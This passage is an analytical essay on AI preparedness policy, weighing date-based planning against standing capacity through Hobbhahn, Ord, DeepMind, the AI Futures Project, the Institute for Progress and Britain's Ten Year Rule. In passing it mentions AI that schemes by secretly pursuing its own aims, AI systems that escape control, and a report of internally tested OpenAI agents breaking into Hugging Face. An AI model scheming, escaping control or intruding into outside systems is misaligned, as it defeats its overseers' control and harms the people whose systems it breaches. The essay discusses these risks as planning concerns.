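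Some of the dates also led people to act at a useful time. Under the NSA's timetable, new equipment for the most sensitive US networks must use quantum-resistant ciphers from 1 January 2027, a month after the agency's warning. Suppliers could learn about that rule without waiting for an AI discovery. But equipment bought before the deadline may stay in service for many years, and the NSA now expects some of it to need replacing.

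## What are the arguments for planning by date or spending less?

One argument for planning by date is that a deadline can get work done even if the forecast behind it is wrong, as happened with the timetables for replacing old ciphers. People who want to spend less on preparation argue that AI will change the world more slowly than its builders expect, or that the money would do more good elsewhere.

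### What a deadline adds to a plan

Many preparations work only when several organisations have finished their parts. Suppose five companies each control one link in a software supply chain, and the chain stays vulnerable until all five have switched to a new cipher. If each picks a finishing date at random within the next ten years, the average company finishes in year 5, but the last finishes in year 8.3 on average. If they all agree on year 5, the chain is secure more than three years sooner on average, though the average company finishes no earlier.

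Chip companies used Moore's law as a shared timetable. Sarma and colleagues think common dates for AI could help people coordinate safety research, infrastructure and regulation. They also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they may all err in the same direction. Everyone who relied on the common date would then make the same mistake.

Planning for a near date also forces people to set priorities. In *What's the short timeline plan* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, asked what should happen if AI could replace a top researcher at a leading company by 2027. He wrote that a plan for that date must have companies protect their models and most valuable methods from theft, and make sure that the first AI able to speed up safety research isn't scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own aims. He put less essential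 measures in a second layer.

One reader of Hobbhahn's post pointed out that he had assumed governments would not react in time, and so had left out work that might make them react. This suggests that planning for a near date can make a plan too narrow. Another reader thought the plan's essential layer still included safeguards that a company could probably skip without disaster.

Working back from a date can also show that a preparation will finish too late. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a year-by-year road map to 2040, depends on a deal in which the United States and China inspect each other's data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare, so work started this month would finish between December 2027 and December 2028. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as the median date for the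 full automation of AI research. If that is right, even two years of preparation would finish just in time. If the group's November forecast of 2027 is right, even one year would probably be too long, and the two governments would still have to negotiate.

A planner who believes the 2027 date should therefore look for a deal that needs less technology. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union proved they were giving up bombers by sawing them in half on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. He suggests that countries might likewise destroy matching numbers of AI chips. A planner with no date could have kept the advanced monitoring system on a list for years and not noticed that it might not be ready in time.

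Plan A also has deadlines for finishing. Its planners expect that inspectors would miss about 1.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a country cheating with those chips would need somewhat more than a decade to build an AI that gave it a decisive advantage. Arms agreements also tend to collapse, and computing gets cheaper every year. The planners therefore want to finish the work the deal makes possible within a decade or two. An obvious weakness of the plan is that it assumes the American government makes only good choices.

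MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that some preparations are possible only before AI starts to speed up research. They imagine technology advancing ten times as fast while people think and institutions meet at their usual speed. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its advisory meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. At ten times the pace, technology would advance as much in those 15 days as it now does in 150. Officials could change such a rule calmly today, but changing it during an emergency might take longer than the emergency lasts. Nobody knows the deadline for this work, so the argument supports starting now at least as much as it supports planning for a particular year.

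### Safety methods for short notice

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind say they are highly uncertain about when powerful AI will arrive but find it plausible by 2030. They therefore want their approach to be "anytime", meaning that developers could put the safety measures in place quickly if they suddenly needed them. This favours methods that fit the way companies already train models over others that might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time.

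Suppose one method is ready now and would avert 40 of 100 units of damage, while a stronger one would avert 80 but needs eight years of research. The stronger method is the better choice only if there is a more than even chance that onset is over eight years away. Ord's March forecast puts that chance at about 65 per cent, so the stronger method would avert 52 units on average, compared with 40 for the quick one. Funding both would avert 66, because the quick method would still help if AI came before the stronger one was ready. On the AI Futures Project's November forecast, the stronger method would avert almost nothing. The forecast date can therefore matter a great deal to someone choosing between research programmes, but much less to an organisation that can afford several.

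The anytime approach relies on what Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity. They expect no large, discontinuous jump in general ability as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. This assumption doesn't limit how fast abilities can grow. If AI researchers multiplied the research effort within a month, abilities could rise sharply in that month without breaking the assumption, and developers would have only weeks to test and adjust their safeguards. The approach also still uses forecasts, since developers would time some protections by estimating when a model will reach a dangerous threshold.

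### Hedging against early arrival while funding slow work

Ord thinks governments and AI safety specialists are making opposite mistakes. In the essay Forethought published in March, he urged governments to do more about early arrival, when they would be least prepared. People who already work on AI safety may be betting on an early date rather than just hedging against one. Ord compares the problem to a town beside a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town can't build earthworks to divert the lava within a year, so it needs an evacuation plan now. But if it makes only that plan and the volcano stays quiet for ten years, it will have wasted time it could have used to build the earthworks.

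Founding a research field, training students and rising to a senior post in government all take years to produce results. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a substantial effect, and gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time. The book's expected value is therefore 80 per cent of what it would be if AI could not arrive first. At those odds, a five-year project is worth choosing over a quick one if it would do at least 1.25 times as much good. If the chance of arrival within five years were 80 per cent, the project would have to do five times as much good.

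This calculation counts a project as worthless if AI arrives before it pays off. That is too harsh for some projects, since a half-trained group of students can still help. The calculation also ignores an advantage of work that pays off quickly, which is that fewer people are doing it now than will be later. Ord roughly guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that AI arrives first.

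Planning for a late date also means planning for a different world. By 2035 the United States will have had at least one new president, other companies may lead the field, and they may be using different technology, since today's language models did not exist nine years before Ord wrote. Ord therefore advises people who plan for late arrival to avoid work that depends on present details and not to give up their principles to please whoever is in charge now.

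Ord thinks individuals don't each have to cover every date, as long as somebody is working on each plausible period. A government agency can divide the work this way within its own budget. An agency that needs three years to build a testing team could also pay for a small group that borrows staff, rents computers and can run basic tests within a few months, in case a jump comes before the full team is ready.

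### Is it a mistake to minimise regret?

Ord says a common error is choosing the plan that minimises regret instead of the one that does the most good. People imagine spending years on a project that AI suddenly makes pointless, and they avoid it so that they won't feel like a "chump". But a bet can turn out badly and still have been the right decision.

Decision theorists use "regret" differently, to mean the gap between what an option delivers and what the best option would have delivered in the same future. Suppose a slow project is worth 100 if AI arrives late and nothing if it arrives early, while a quick project is worth 30 either way. The largest possible regret is 30 for the slow project, if AI arrives early, and 70 for the quick one, if AI arrives late. A planner who minimises the largest possible regret would choose the slow project. Ord's criticism applies to people who worry about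 losing the 30 but ignore the 70 they might miss.

The formal method is also flawed because it ignores probabilities. It would favour the slow project even if late arrival had only a 5 per cent chance, when the slow project would be worth 5 on average and the quick one 30. Analysts who use Robust Decision Making can avoid this by reporting the odds at which the choice changes. The slow project is better whenever the chance of late arrival is above 30 per cent, so an official who puts it at 40 per cent and one who puts it at 90 can still agree. Someone who trusts a forecast as much as Ord trusts his should maximise the expected benefit, since the formal method is for groups that cannot agree on a forecast.

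### Which measures depend on the date

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on when advanced AI arrives. Some are worth having on any date, some make sense only if a particular forecast is right, and some can wait until people observe an AI ability or effect. Applying this to four measures gives the following result.

| Measure | How the date matters | What has to exist beforehand |
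|---|---|---|
| A government team that tests models | Useful on any date that leaves time to build it | Money, staff and agreements with developers |
| A rule that developers must be able to stop theft by a leading state before they train larger models | Worth its high cost only if dangerous models are near | A forecast that officials review often |
| Limiting a model with strong hacking abilities to vetted users | Starts when tests show the ability | Access to models before release, and people who can test them |
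| Extra payments to workers whom AI displaces | Start when job losses appear | A law, a budget and a payment system |

Officials need a forecast only to decide whether to adopt the rule about theft. They can wait for evidence before imposing the limits on a hacking model or making the payments to workers, but the people and systems needed to do so have to be in place beforehand.

Waiting for job losses before responding also depends on an unstated forecast, since it works only if the losses build up gradually. If AI took over much office work within a year, retraining might be useless because comparable jobs would no longer exist. Similarly, the testing team is useful on "any date" only if that date is at least three years away. Sarma and colleagues accept that their categories overlap. Their scheme still uses forecasts, mainly to show officials what to watch and when to reconsider the policies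 that depend on a date.

### Is almost any spending justified?

Winter and Bullock propose a programme to give governments better information and more expert staff, and they want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on it. They argue that even if a measure has a 95 per cent chance of being wasted, a 5 per cent chance of helping with the most important invention in history would justify the cost a thousand times over.

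That depends on how much the measure would help. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give CAISI, the US government's testing centre, at least $84 million a year. Suppose a badly handled transition to advanced AI would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, and the money has a 5 per cent chance of having any effect. One year's budget would then break even if that effect lowered the chance of a badly handled transition by about one in 60,000. The centre would probably manage that. But with the same 5 per cent chance of working, a measure that lowered the risk by one in a million would be worth only $5 million, even with stakes this large.

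Preparing for pandemics or nuclear war could pass the same test, and governments can't spend almost unlimited money on every risk. If an extra $84 million produced benefits worth 1,000 times its cost at CAISI and 3,000 times its cost at a vaccine programme, the government should fund the vaccines first. Sarma and colleagues similarly write that, taken to extremes, the common argument that preparing too little costs more than preparing too much "can justify almost any level of precautionary spending".

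Extra money also buys less when few experts are left to hire. If 300 people in a country can test the most capable models for dangerous abilities, and 280 of them already do so for companies or research institutes, a larger government budget will mostly move them from one employer to another. Winter and Bullock themselves list recruiting scarce experts among the tasks that take years. Political capital is limited too, because a legislature that spends a session on one AI bill has less time for the next.

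The most serious omission is that a failed measure may do harm, not just waste money. Suppose a rule has a 5 per cent chance of doing 100 units of good and a 10 per cent chance of doing 60 units of harm. On average it does one unit of harm, not counting the cost of running it. Sarma and colleagues describe how a badly designed rule could burden start-ups more than large companies, concentrate power by discouraging open-source development, or prevent defenders from using AI tools. These harms are easy to underestimate because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued.

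Winter and Bullock know this, and they tell governments to be wary of counterproductive measures. They also reject the argument that an "infinite" risk of catastrophe justifies strict regulation now, because the benefits of AI might be infinite too. The same objection limits their own argument, because when the stakes are enormous, a small chance of doing damage matters as much as a small chance of helping.

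Their case is strongest for measures that can do little harm and have small budgets today, such as hiring testers. CAISI's budget is so small that Congress could multiply it several times before other uses for the money became a serious objection.

### Five tests for low-regret measures

The Institute for Progress is more selective. In an August report on the possible automation of AI research, it proposes 23 measures that it says pass five tests. A measure should target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and preferably speed it up. It should be cheap, or useful for something else, if the feared risks never appear. It should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries, or create a regulatory system that somebody is likely to misuse.

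These tests address the harm that bad rules can do, and they explain some of the report's restraint. It recommends that companies publish figures on how much of their research AI does, but it opposes requiring this by law and would limit legal duties to information about managing risk. It asks CAISI to write guidelines on which risks would trigger which response, but doesn't ask anyone to commit to them yet. Fist and colleagues say in their summary that they aren't certain the benefits of slowing risky AI research would outweigh the drawbacks, and they chose measures that don't depend on the answer.

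The tests leave out two considerations, the first of which is staff. The report would have CAISI write the guidelines, advise senior officials, send people to work inside AI companies, help lead a consortium on verification technology and head its prize competitions. Each task may be low-regret alone, but CAISI would be doing them all with a staff that the institute would like to increase to 184.

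The other is how a measure's effects change over time. The 23 include tighter controls on exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which are meant to give the United States more time. Ord warns that such controls could backfire by 2035, since they give China a strong incentive to build its own chip industry and 13 years to do it. They could help if advanced AI arrives in 2028 and hurt if it arrives in 2040. Under Sarma and colleagues' sorting, that makes them a bet on an early date. A sixth test could be whether the measure would still look sensible if advanced AI arrived ten years later than its supporters expect.

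### The case that AI will spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI calls for the kind of emergency planning its developers recommend. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare it to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy. A company has to alter its products, habits and often legal arrangements before it can rely on a new tool, and it moves most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, AI's effects on the world will not jump when its test scores do, so society will usually have time to adapt.

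Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, meaning defences that limit harm whatever its cause, and they want governments to gather better evidence about AI's risks. Much of this overlaps with standing capacity. Offline backups, faster software repairs and incident reporting are useful whether AI changes the world in three years or thirty. Someone persuaded by their essay would probably fund these measures before a specialist team for AI systems that escape control, and would resist restrictions on who may use a model, because Narayanan and Kapoor think that concentrating AI in a few hands makes society more fragile.

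The events of 2026 give this view some support. No catastrophe followed the release of models with strong hacking abilities, and open-source projects were slow to patch the flaws that AI found, much as the essay would predict. But slow adoption is dangerous when defenders move more slowly than attackers. A hospital has to test a patch, get approvals and wait for a maintenance window before installing it, while a criminal can exploit the flaw without any of those steps.

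Some dangers don't depend on adoption. Agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face in July, so the harm did not require any customer to buy or trust the model. How fast ordinary firms adopt AI is also a poor guide to how fast a company can use AI to improve its own models. Slow diffusion is therefore a good reason to expect warning before job losses, but a weak reason to expect it before a laboratory accident.

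A more radical version would leave nearly everything to the market. Winter and Bullock discuss the libertarian writer Adam Thierer, who wants governments to enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. They reply that this position usually rests on an unstated doubt that AI will become very powerful, and that nobody would leave the sale of nuclear weapons to the market. The reply is fair if AI becomes comparably important militarily, but that is what the two sides dispute.

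### How readiness fades

Capacity that nobody uses is an easy target for budget cuts. Suppose officials have a 10 per cent chance each year of permanently closing an established testing team. If the jump has a hazard rate of 50 per cent a year, the team will still exist when it is needed about 83 per cent of the time, but at a hazard rate of 5 per cent, only about a third of the time. Standing capacity is therefore least dependable when the jump comes late, which is also when a date is least useful. Regular work partly reduces the risk of closure, because a team that tests every new model has results to show at each budget round.

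A reassuring date can do as much damage, as Britain found between the world wars. In August 1919 the Cabinet told the armed forces to prepare their budgets on the assumption that the British Empire would fight no great war for ten years. That forecast proved correct. In 1928 ministers, urged on by Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, turned this Ten Year Rule into a standing assumption that at any given date no great war would come for ten years. The assumption was wrong from September 1929, ten years before the Second World War began, but nobody could have known that at the time.

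Under the rule, officials assumed each day that there would be no war for the next ten years, so a department whose preparations took five years never had to start them. Officials were supposed to review the rule every year, but it stayed in force unless somebody made a convincing case against it, and there was little evidence of a coming war until it was late to begin preparing.

Annual defence spending fell from £766 million in 1919–20 to about £102 million in 1932. Most of that drop came from demobilisation after the war, and historians disagree about how much of the rest was due to the rule rather than the Treasury's general wish to save money. The Cabinet abandoned the rule in March 1932, after Japan had invaded Manchuria, but did not approve its first expansion of the air force until July 1934.

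A government that planned around Ord's median of 2038 would run a similar risk, because the same forecast gives a one-in-ten chance of arrival within about three years. The plan would be safer if the 2038 assumption expired every year unless officials who wanted to wait could justify it again with current evidence.
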